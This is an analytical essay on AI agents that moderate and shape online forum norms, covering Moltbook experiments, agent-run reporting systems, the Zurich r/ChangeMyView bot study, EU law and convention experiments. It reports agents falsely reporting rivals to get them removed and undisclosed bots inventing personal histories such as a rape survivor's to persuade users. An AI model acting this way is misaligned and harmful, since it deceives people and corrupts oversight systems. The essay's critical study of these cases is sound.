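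Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week to test how much the files matter. Five used the same model and differed only in SOUL.md. The agent with the default file used 10.8 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences. An agent whose file made it a contrarian used 32.7, and one instructed to speak rarely but with certainty used 3.2. Agents with the default file but four other models used between 13.6 and 20.2.

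The exact figures are unreliable because the list of phrases included "but" and "however", which often express no disagreement, and each configuration had only one agent. Still, the contrarian's threefold increase is large enough that the file probably had a real effect.

If two hundred of these contrarians joined a submolt, they would question weak claims because their operators had written similar files, and they would do the same anywhere else. An observer might mistake this behavior for a strong community norm.

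The source of the complaints about token spam is also unclear. Agents may have learned from one another that such posts were unwelcome, or their operators may have told them to value good conversation. The complaints could also come from training, since models learned partly from Reddit, where people have complained about spam for years. Humans may also have written some of them. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* describes a security flaw, since fixed, that let anyone impersonate any agent on the site.

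To tell these explanations apart, researchers could place identical agents in different submolts and see whether their behaviour diverged. Wynn and colleagues ruled out training as the source by using made-up norms in the laboratory, but an objection to spam could have almost any source, including training.

Some evidence suggests that the forum itself influences agents. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their profile descriptions. For 71 percent of the 9,214 agents studied, posts matched the description less closely after the agent's most popular post than before it. Approval from other agents may have drawn them away from their original personas. But agents' activity also tended to drift from their descriptions over time, so the upvotes may not be the cause. An agent's public profile may also differ from its instructions in SOUL.md.

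If a submolt's norms come from its members' private files, the community has no single prompt to edit. Agents could discuss a change for weeks and still read the old instructions at the start of their next session. Operators can edit the files or let agents edit their own, but the community can't make them do either.

### Designing enforcement that agents can't easily abuse

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt ask how a platform could deliberately use agents to police one another. They simulated agents competing to market products, attract chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. Every agent received the norms in writing and could report others. Half the agents were built to comply. The rest were bad actors, either prompted to win at all costs or given extra training on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice.

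The simplest system removed an agent after a single report. Bad agents with the extra training exploited this in the marketing and chatbot simulations by falsely reporting their competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained them to make false reports. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent mostly reported accurately, probably because overfishing by others reduced its own catch.

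Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent system gives each agent a reliability score that depends on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that a small language model has checked and upheld, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how harshly false reports count. The system then works like this:

1. A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3.
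2. When it reports another agent, the system adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score.
3. Once that score reaches 2/3, the model checks the target's recent behaviour and the system removes the target if it finds a clear violation.
4. The system updates the reliability of everyone whose report contributed, and resets the suspicion score.

With k at 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reliability from 2/3 to 1/3, a second lowers it to 1/6, and a third to about 1/10. An agent can't protect itself for long by mixing in accurate reports. After ten accurate and ten false ones, its reliability would be about 0.07, compared with 0.52 if every report counted equally.

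Ye and Steinhardt tested five systems in twelve combinations of simulation and bad actor, measuring how well each removed violators without removing compliant agents. The escalating penalties came first or second in eleven of them. A harsher system, which removed anyone who filed a false report, did best when prompts explicitly told bad agents to misuse reports, but in one other combination it did worse than removing agents at random. A platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would therefore do better with the escalating penalties.

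These results depend on simplifying assumptions that may not hold on a real forum. Agents were either good or bad, and removed agents couldn't return. On Moltbook, an operator who managed to register again would start with a clean record. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might target the model that checks the reports.

A mixed forum would have another problem if the model checked reports only against the written rules. Suppose a regular in the recovery forum reports three newcomers for telling people what to do after a relapse. The model would reject all three reports because the comments broke no written rule. The regular's reliability would fall to about 1/10, and the system would give little weight to reports from someone whose judgment of the forum's norms was better than the model's.

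## Disclosure, consent and appeal: the r/ChangeMyView experiment and European law

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with some members of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Members of the forum expected to be arguing with people, whereas agents on Moltbook can expect most other accounts to be agents.

These agents did not moderate. They removed nothing, and *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the agents' comments, found only two that cited the forum's norms. But the case shows what a community objects to when agents act on its members without its knowledge, and an enforcement agent could provoke most of the same objections.

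### How the experiment worked

People on r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum had about 3.8 million members and banned undisclosed bots and AI-written comments.

The researchers published their draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), without their names. It describes the following procedure:

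1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas, so that it would fit the community's style and unwritten norms.
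3. The software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else, and the team continued with the other 13. The draft reports that no member suggested that the comments came from an AI. Automated defences therefore seem to have done better than members at detecting the bots, although they may have reacted to new accounts behaving oddly rather than to the text.

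The draft compares how often each kind of comment won a delta:

| Source of the comment | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |
| Model trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Models that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Models that also had a profile of the author | 18.0% | 13–25% |

The profiles added little, if anything, since the last two rates differ by much less than the margin of error. The model trained to fit in with the community did worst of the three.

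These rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the team had answered by then, because it left out posts that were later deleted. Over the whole experiment, The Decoder reports, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, a rate of about 8 percent. That is nearly three times the human rate, but the comparison is rough because the human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however careless, while each bot comment was the best of 16 attempts.

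A fairer comparison in the draft is with individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The models with profiles did better than 99 percent of them. This is good evidence that models from 2024 were already very persuasive in this forum, though a delta doesn't show whether the author still held the new view a week later.

### The invented lives

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes three accounts from the experiment. One wrote as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another as a Black man who criticised Black Lives Matter, and a third as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter.

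Such claims were common. Jaidka and Ahmed used a model to label the archived comments and found that 42.9 percent claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience like immigration. About 65 percent appealed to supposed personal experience, and 4 percent to formal qualifications. The categories include harmless claims as well as shocking ones. A manual check of 100 identity labels found no systematic errors.

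Nobody can tell how much the invented personal histories helped to persuade people, because the experiment did not deliberately vary them and the archive does not record which condition produced each comment.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling model's prompt, which also falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

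### What the community objected to

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. On April 26 the moderators told the members about the experiment and said they would have refused permission if asked. They also complained to the university and asked it to stop the team from publishing, arguing that publication would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent.

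The moderators were open to research. They had helped with earlier studies, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who hadn't agreed. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one moderator said the Zurich study was different because the researchers had not asked first and had manipulated members instead of observing them.

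Other critics worried about the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A debating forum depends on this trust more than most forums do. A member who changes their mind after reading a rape survivor's account has treated it as testimony, and an invented account has no value as testimony.

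An agent that enforces norms has little reason to invent a life story, but it could easily operate in secret, without the community's permission, and study people's posting histories. Reading a history can be acceptable. The moderator who had to interpret "I'm a real woman" looked up the user's past activity, and most members would probably want a moderator to do so. They expect moderators to judge them by their conduct in the forum, but they don't expect a stranger to work out their ethnicity and politics to argue with them more effectively.

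### How the university and Reddit responded

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow all of it. The draft simply states that the committee had approved the study.

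When the moderators complained, the university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator. But it called the risks minimal and the insights important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the story spread, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

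The university then told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. It also left the members of r/ChangeMyView with nobody clearly accountable to them, much as Wikipedia's editors had trouble establishing who was responsible for TomWikiAssist.

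Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

### Should researchers run undisclosed accounts?

The researchers had a serious argument for not asking for consent. People behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, and malicious operators won't ask for consent, so an experiment that does may underestimate what a hostile botnet could do. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified when research has high social value, though she stressed consent and engaging with the community first.

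But the team could have consulted the moderators without alerting every member. Another option, suggested by a commenter on Retraction Watch's article, was to ask members in advance whether they would accept a certain type of deceptive experiment, without telling them when it would happen. Most would probably have refused, but that is a poor reason not to ask them.

Some members also objected on scientific grounds, doubting that the researchers could know that the accounts they were persuading belonged to people. If other undisclosed bots were active in the forum, the experiment may partly have measured how well one bot persuades another.

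Several of the counterspeech experiments, including the one by Bär and colleagues, also used accounts that looked like ordinary people. Most people will find these experiments easier to accept than the Zurich study, because the accounts didn't claim to be survivors of anything and the people they answered had just posted hate in public.

The argument from necessity is weaker for such research, because undisclosed accounts are necessary only when they are themselves the subject of study. A forum that plans to use a labelled agent needs to know how people react to labelled agents, and secret accounts can't provide that evidence. Podolak and colleagues ran their study with a bot that identified itself, and Foote and colleagues asked people to take part, although most of those they invited never responded.

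### How people judge a machine moderator

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people reject a fair decision once they learn that a machine made it, partly because the experiments compare the machine with different alternatives.

Pan and colleagues surveyed Facebook users to measure the effects of who makes a decision and whether the user agrees with it. Each of the 93 participants judged four decisions, drawn from nine posts that people strongly disagreed about. The researchers randomly chose whether each post was described as left up or taken down. Participants rated their satisfaction, their trust, the fairness of the process and its right to decide. These ratings formed a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

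Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 higher than juries of users. Algorithms scored 0.78 lower than paid contractors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the outcome mattered far more. About 7.4 points separated people who fully agreed from people who fully disagreed.

The last comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast because it sets the most extreme difference in agreement against the difference between two decision-makers. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and each step corresponded to 1.87 points of legitimacy. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel therefore raised legitimacy about as much as moving someone one step closer to agreeing.

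When participants compared all four decision-makers, 51 percent named the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34 percent named it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding. Some trusted it only if people checked its work or heard appeals.

A much larger experiment found an advantage for algorithmic moderation. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,870 people in representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw the deletion of a comment containing either hate speech or swearing, and learned whether a person or an algorithm had deleted it. The deletion notice gave no explanation, a link to the community guidelines or a specific reason.

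Participants found the algorithm more transparent than the human moderator, especially when there was no explanation, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people assume that an algorithm follows fixed rules, whereas an unexplained human decision could have any motive. Linking to the guidelines made participants think the outcome less fair and trust the moderator less. Many forums link to their guidelines, but an agent that can give a specific reason doesn't need to.

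*Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne et al., 2022) compared how people respond to moderation by an AI and by fellow users. Participants spent two days on a simulated social network and saw moderated comments there. When the moderator was an AI, participants trusted the decision less and saw less accountability in the system, particularly if it wasn't clear that the comment was harassment. They did not rate the AI's moderation as less fair or less objective.

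In the most recent of these studies, *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, Wiesner (2026) showed 572 Austrian internet users hypothetical cases that varied the offence, the moderator, the response and whether there was an explanation. Barr, in an article of the same title, reports that these participants also generally trusted human moderators more than AI. They preferred deletion for insults and responses such as counterspeech for misinformation. Their political identity and attitude to censorship influenced their answers.

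These results are easier to reconcile if people think machines apply rules consistently but have poor judgment. They would then accept a machine's decisions in clear cases and want a person to handle ambiguous ones. The difference also seems small compared with the effect of agreeing with the outcome, though only Pan and colleagues measured both in the same way.

Participants in these experiments mostly judged how someone else's comment was handled. People whose own comments are removed have more reason to care who removed them and whether anyone will consider an appeal.

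### One removed comment under the Digital Services Act

European law gives that person some rights. Suppose that the recovery forum belongs to a large commercial platform that operates in the EU. The platform's model removes the newcomer's comment about medication under a site-wide rule against medical advice. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on how online services handle content, applies at three points:

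1. **Before he posts.** Under Article 14, the platform's terms must explain in clear language how it moderates content, including any use of algorithmic decision-making and human review.
2. **When the comment disappears.** Under Article 17, the platform must give him a statement of reasons. This has to identify the rule and the facts behind the decision, explain how he can challenge it, and tell him whether software detected the comment or decided to remove it.
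3. **When he objects.** Under Article 20, he has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on his complaint, and the platform may not decide it solely by automated means.

If he loses, Article 21 lets him take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform has to engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to accept its decision. He can also go to court.

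The Act therefore lets a model remove the comment on its own and requires human involvement only if the author complains. This is a reasonable compromise for a platform that handles millions of posts, but a tired reviewer may approve whatever the model decided. Even a careful one applies the platform's terms and may know nothing about the recovery forum.

Article 17 covers restrictions, such as removing or demoting a post or suspending an account, but not public replies. If an agent left the newcomer's comment up but publicly told him that he was endangering a vulnerable woman, he would have no right under these articles to reasons or an appeal, although he might well find the reply more humiliating than a quiet removal.

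### Which forums have these duties

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a service, which means that a member's rights depend on who runs the forum and whose rule the comment broke:

| Who removes the comment | Must the author get reasons? | Must a person help decide complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| A large platform applying its own terms | Yes | Yes |
| A small company that runs its own forum | Yes | No |
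| Volunteers applying their community's rules on a large platform | Probably not | Probably not |
| A hobbyist who runs a server for free | Possibly not | No |

A company counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Small companies are exempt from Article 20 but not from Articles 14 and 17. The hobbyist may fall outside the Act altogether, because it covers only services normally provided for payment. Payment can include advertising, so a free forum with adverts may still be covered.

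Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies when a provider restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the provider's own terms. A volunteer moderator is a user of Reddit, and the rule "answer from your own experience" is not part of Reddit's contract with its users. On a plain reading, a moderator who removes a newcomer's comment under that rule therefore has no obligations to the newcomer under the Act.

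Rules Hub makes this harder to decide. Moderators write the rule and choose the penalty, but Reddit's model assesses whether a comment breaks the rule, and Reddit's software removes it. The Act defines content moderation as something providers do, "whether automated or not". Reddit could argue that the volunteers made the decision and merely used its tool. A newcomer could reply that no volunteer saw the comment. The newcomer's argument seems stronger when the model removes comments outright than when it sends them to a queue, but the Act doesn't settle the matter.

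A volunteer community can also choose to adopt the same protections. It could announce that it uses an agent, attach a reason to each removal and name a moderator to read complaints. Of these, only reading complaints takes much time.

### Reading figures on appeals

The Act also requires platforms above the size limit to publish regular reports on their moderation. The reports must include the number of complaints, the number of decisions the platform reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and error rate of its automated tools.

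Such figures are easy to misread. Suppose a model removes 10,000 comments, 300 authors complain and staff restore 90 of the comments. The platform has reversed 30 percent of the challenged decisions but only 0.9 percent of all its decisions. A critic could quote the first figure to argue that the model is terrible, while the company could use the second to call it excellent.

The real error rate is probably below 30 percent, because people are more likely to complain when they think they will win. It is probably above 0.9 percent, because many people with good grounds never complain, particularly newcomers who don't know that they can. To estimate it, somebody has to review a random sample of removals without knowing what the model decided.

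The share of decisions that a platform automates is also a poor measure of how much judgment it has delegated. A filter that removes a million identical spam links will push that share close to 100 percent, even if people decide every difficult case. A community that wants to judge its agent needs separate figures for each rule, since the agent may be nearly perfect at removing spam but poor at moderating advice after a relapse.

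### Telling people they are talking to an AI

The Digital Services Act covers agents that remove comments, while the EU's AI Act covers agents that reply to them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where the AI's involvement would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

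The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, although some businesses expected a delay because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. The package deferred only some of the Article 50 obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes the article as four separate obligations, which also cover synthetic content, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data. The European Commission published its final guidelines on these obligations on July 20, 2026.

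The provider of an AI system is generally whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. Reddit would be the provider of an agent it built for its moderators. A charity that builds its own reply bot on a commercial model could be the provider, even though another company trained the model. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that providers' duties extend to in-house chatbots.

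Accounts like those on r/ChangeMyView would seem to clearly breach this duty if it applied to them, since they talked directly to people who had no idea they were dealing with an AI. The duty didn't apply at the time of the experiment, and it might not apply to a repeat because the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Forum members may therefore have to rely on ethics committees to protect them from researchers, and the Zurich committee's advice wasn't binding.

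Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure would not be enough, and want independent auditors to examine how agents build credibility. A labelled agent can still overwhelm somebody with references or play on their existing beliefs. But a label would have dealt with the false testimony, because readers would hardly have believed a rape survivor's story from an account marked as a bot.

The label also helps a person decide how to reply. The newcomer may apologise or explain himself if a volunteer sends him a reminder, but if he knows that it came from an agent, he can ignore its tone, check whether it understood his comment and ask for a moderator.

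### Rules that communities write about AI

Many communities have their own written rules about AI. *AI Rules* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) uses data collected on more than 300,000 subreddits in the summer of 2023 and again a year later. Of the 80,290 English-language communities that had written rules, about 3 percent had one about AI. Among the largest 1 percent of these communities, almost 19 percent did.

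The number of communities with such rules nearly doubled within the year. A later version of the research, which ran to November 2024, found that the number had more than doubled in 16 months (Stanley, 2025, *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI*). These counts are now two years old, and the current number is probably much higher.

Some of the rules ban AI content completely, some ban it in certain cases and others require members to disclose it. They were most common in communities about art and celebrities, and often dealt with images. The usual justifications were quality and authenticity. Communities for social support were less likely to have such rules, though their members don't necessarily welcome AI. Stanley notes that close-knit communities may rely on informal norms instead of written rules. Members of the recovery forum might find it too obvious to write down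 that someone who relapses deserves a human answer.

An outsider's agent can't read an unwritten norm of this kind. But a written rule doesn't stop an operator who is willing to break it, as happened on r/ChangeMyView. The subreddit's rule did help after the experiment came to light, because the moderators could point to a specific promise that the researchers had broken, and the researchers had to admit it. Lloyd wants platforms to let each community set its own AI policy and to provide tools that help moderators detect AI.

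Most of this rule-making concerns what members may post, but a community that uses an agent to enforce its norms also needs rules for the agent. The recovery forum could decide that the agent must identify itself, may remove spam but only flag advice, may not look at what members post elsewhere on the site, and must name a moderator whenever it acts. Members could debate these limits before the agent starts operating, an opportunity that members of r/ChangeMyView did not have.

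## Experiments on mixed groups: when agents change what a group agrees on

A community can limit what its agent may remove, but the agent can still influence how members talk. If it comments in hundreds of threads, people may pick up its phrases and assumptions, as they do from one another. Experiments have begun to measure this in groups of people and agents. So far the groups have only had to agree on trivial things, such as how to describe a shape, so the results don't yet support conclusions about values.

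### One shape, forty rounds

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents affect conventions, the shared ways of speaking or acting that a group settles on through repeated interaction. Groups of 24 players all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were. People earned money for high scores, and the agents had instructions to maximise theirs. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were AIs or how many there were.

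Chen and colleagues varied the number of agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Agents | People | Final agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with 3 agents and those with 18 agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. With 3 agents, players compared the figure to something familiar, and the words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they listed its parts, using words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Descriptions' reliance on real-world comparisons, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18.

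It took fewer agents to influence a group's wording than its ideas. When agents made up a third of the group, their influence over the final wording was 60.7 percent, according to Chen and colleagues. This figure is adjusted for the number of players on each side, so 50 percent would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. When the lasting words were new, the average agent used them about one and a half times as often as the average person, so agents accounted for roughly 44 percent of the early uses. On the same adjusted scale, the agents' influence over ideas was only about 36 percent at that point, but it reached 100 percent when they made up three quarters of the group.

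### Why the agents' wording spread

The same model wrote all the agents' descriptions, so they were much more alike than the people's even before any interaction. The agents also changed their descriptions less from round to round, while people borrowed more from their partners, especially in the first 20 rounds. Someone who met five agents in a row would read nearly the same description five times.

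People resisted at first. After the exchanges, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine of their own and asked whether the partner was an AI and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Other things being equal, willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when people believed the partner was an AI. But it rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average. By those estimates, an AI's description would be about as acceptable as a person's if it were two standard deviations closer to the average. As the number of agents grows, they pull the average towards their own wording, which makes that wording easier to accept.

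With 18 agents, the reluctance to copy an AI disappeared and may even have reversed, though this result rests on only six people. Those six also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with 3 agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people conformed without being persuaded.

The payments are a simpler explanation. In a group with 18 agents, 78 percent of a person's partners are agents, so anyone who wants to earn money has reason to write as the agents do. Forum members don't get paid for agreeing, but they want replies and upvotes and don't want their comments removed, which could have a similar effect.

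### Stubborn, accommodating and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues also changed the agents' behaviour while keeping them at a third of the group. They compared the agents' influence over ideas with their influence over words, using a ratio that is 1 when the two are equal.

| Agents | Final agreement | Ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 9.6% lower | 1.30 |
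| Told to copy their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Running on a smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The stubborn agents made it harder for the group to agree, but they had more influence over ideas than over words. The smaller model was too inconsistent to have a steady influence, and the people converged among themselves.

An agent that enforces norms is probably most like the stubborn agents, because it starts from the same instructions every time and has no reason to adopt a member's wording. It may also write far more than any member. Every player in the experiment wrote one sentence per round, but a single moderation account could easily write a fifth of a forum's comments. A forum that wants to keep agents' influence low should therefore track how much they write as well as how many accounts they have.

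### How much weight the experiment can bear

Judging by the numbers of participants, each condition appears to have consisted of a single group. Two all-human groups might easily differ by 8 percent because one of them happened on a good description early. The significance tests can't rule this out, since they compare players who had been influencing one another for 40 rounds. The finding that agreement rose, fell and recovered is therefore tentative, and it doesn't establish that 12.5 percent is a safe share of agents. The explanation has stronger support, because the agents began more alike than the people in every mixed group and the difference between rabbits and triangles is very large.

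The exact proportions probably also depend on the model. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL, a family that newer models have surpassed, and swapping one version for a smaller one turned the worst result into one of the best. The human participants were recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, so they may have borrowed a fluent partner's phrases more readily than native speakers would.

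Chen's players also had no stake in which description of the tangram they settled on. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes groups whose members behave alike from groups that have a norm, which requires shared expectations about how one should behave. The players had a reason to match one another, but no reason to think that someone who saw a rabbit in the shape was doing wrong. Regulars in a recovery forum believe that giving people instructions after a relapse harms them, and they would presumably give up that belief less easily than a description of a tangram.

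### When people see only the total

Cooperation is closer to a real norm. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. A token in the pot is worth 1.5 tokens to the group but returns only 0.375 to whoever gave it, so everyone gains if all contribute, yet each player does better by holding back.

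The researchers labelled the bot as human or as AI. Among 236 participants, average contributions under the two labels differed by only 0.4 tokens, though the researchers had expected people to contribute less alongside an AI. A formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended on what they and the others had given in the previous round. The label also had no detectable effect on whether participants later chose to cooperate with one member of the group.

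This result may differ from the reluctance to copy an AI in the tangram game because players there saw each partner's sentence and could guess who had written it. Mutzner and colleagues showed participants only the group's total, so nobody could tell which tokens came from the bot. Even a bot that never contributed made no significant difference. The researchers say their result depends on individual contributions being hidden, and suggest that the label might matter if people could see what the AI did.

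Forum comments carry names, so labeling an agent can make readers more cautious about its comments. Votes usually appear only as a total, and members can't discount agents' votes if they don't know about them. The study doesn't cover enforcement, since players couldn't punish one another and the bots followed fixed scripts.

### Conventions among agents

Groups of only agents also form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a game in random pairs, with each agent choosing a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

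Some letters won more often than others, even where individual agents had no preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on one Llama model chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game they chose it 56.3 percent of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of success and failure with the two letters. M's advantage then grew as agents met others who had already used it successfully. An operator who tests one agent alone may therefore miss a norm that many copies would produce together.

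Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. Overturning an established convention took between 2 and 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and the letters, compared with about 25 percent in experiments with people. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that a convention can withstand one alternative but give way to another. A small group that can't move a population directly to a new convention can sometimes do it by first moving the population to an intermediate one, though most such detours don't help. Norms among agents may therefore be very stable or very fragile, and it is hard to know which without testing the particular alternative.

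### From conventions to lock-in

Value lock-in would require much more than a group's adopting an agent's vocabulary. The argument that enforcement agents could cause it goes like this:

1. Many forums come to rely on the same model, or on models that judge alike.
2. Their decisions become correlated, so a mistake in one forum recurs in the others.
3. Members learn what the agents remove and write accordingly.
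4. Developers train later models on the adapted text, and those models reproduce the norm more strongly.
5. Agents remove arguments against the norm before these can persuade anybody, and the norm appears to have no opponents.

Forums already have reasons to share models. Reddit supplies the model behind Rules Hub, and volunteers can hardly train their own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes the same pressure to share in fields such as hiring and lending, where few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

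There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some of the models may have seen the answers in training. Part of this agreement may also come from the questions themselves, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than a simple baseline predicts just because some questions are harder than others.

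Moderation seems to leave more room for disagreement than exam questions do. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems judged hate speech and found that their thresholds differed systematically. The Annenberg School for Communication gives the example of a sentence that uses a slur to call a group great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the positive sentiment. Correlated decisions are therefore a danger mainly where forums use the same model.

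The evidence that people adapt is weaker. Chen's players adapted, but they had money at stake. Moderators may also adapt by rewriting their rules to suit a model, as Neumann and colleagues expect. But nobody has measured how much members change their arguments to get them past a model.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* offers the most direct evidence of a feedback loop between models and users. Its mathematical model depends on people counting their own opinions twice. Someone expresses a belief, the AI learns from it and repeats it, and the person takes this as independent confirmation. With 100 users, a false belief becomes permanent if

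100 × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's, with 1 meaning as much as their own. It is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. The condition gets easier to meet as the number of users grows, although people may also give each source less weight in a larger population.

The researchers looked for signs of such a loop in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and two families of OpenAI models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they examined. Over the year as a whole, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, the estimates showed a decline after updates on all six measures, but only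 two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. The data come from private chats, where no moderator removed anything.

No study has tested whether agents remove dissent before it can persuade people, but doing so could make a norm harder to change. Suppose a forum abandons a norm once a quarter of what members read opposes it, and everyone posts equally often. Dissenters can then change the norm if they make up 25 percent of the forum. If an agent removes half of their posts, they need to make up 40 percent, and if it removes nine in ten, 77 percent.

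### One argument in a thousand forums

Imagine 1,000 recovery forums that forbid members to tell people what to do after a relapse. In each one, somebody posts a new argument that the rule should be dropped because advice about medication saves lives. Members may criticise the rules, but the post includes an example of the advice it defends, so each moderator has a 0.1 probability of mistaking the post for a violation and removing it.

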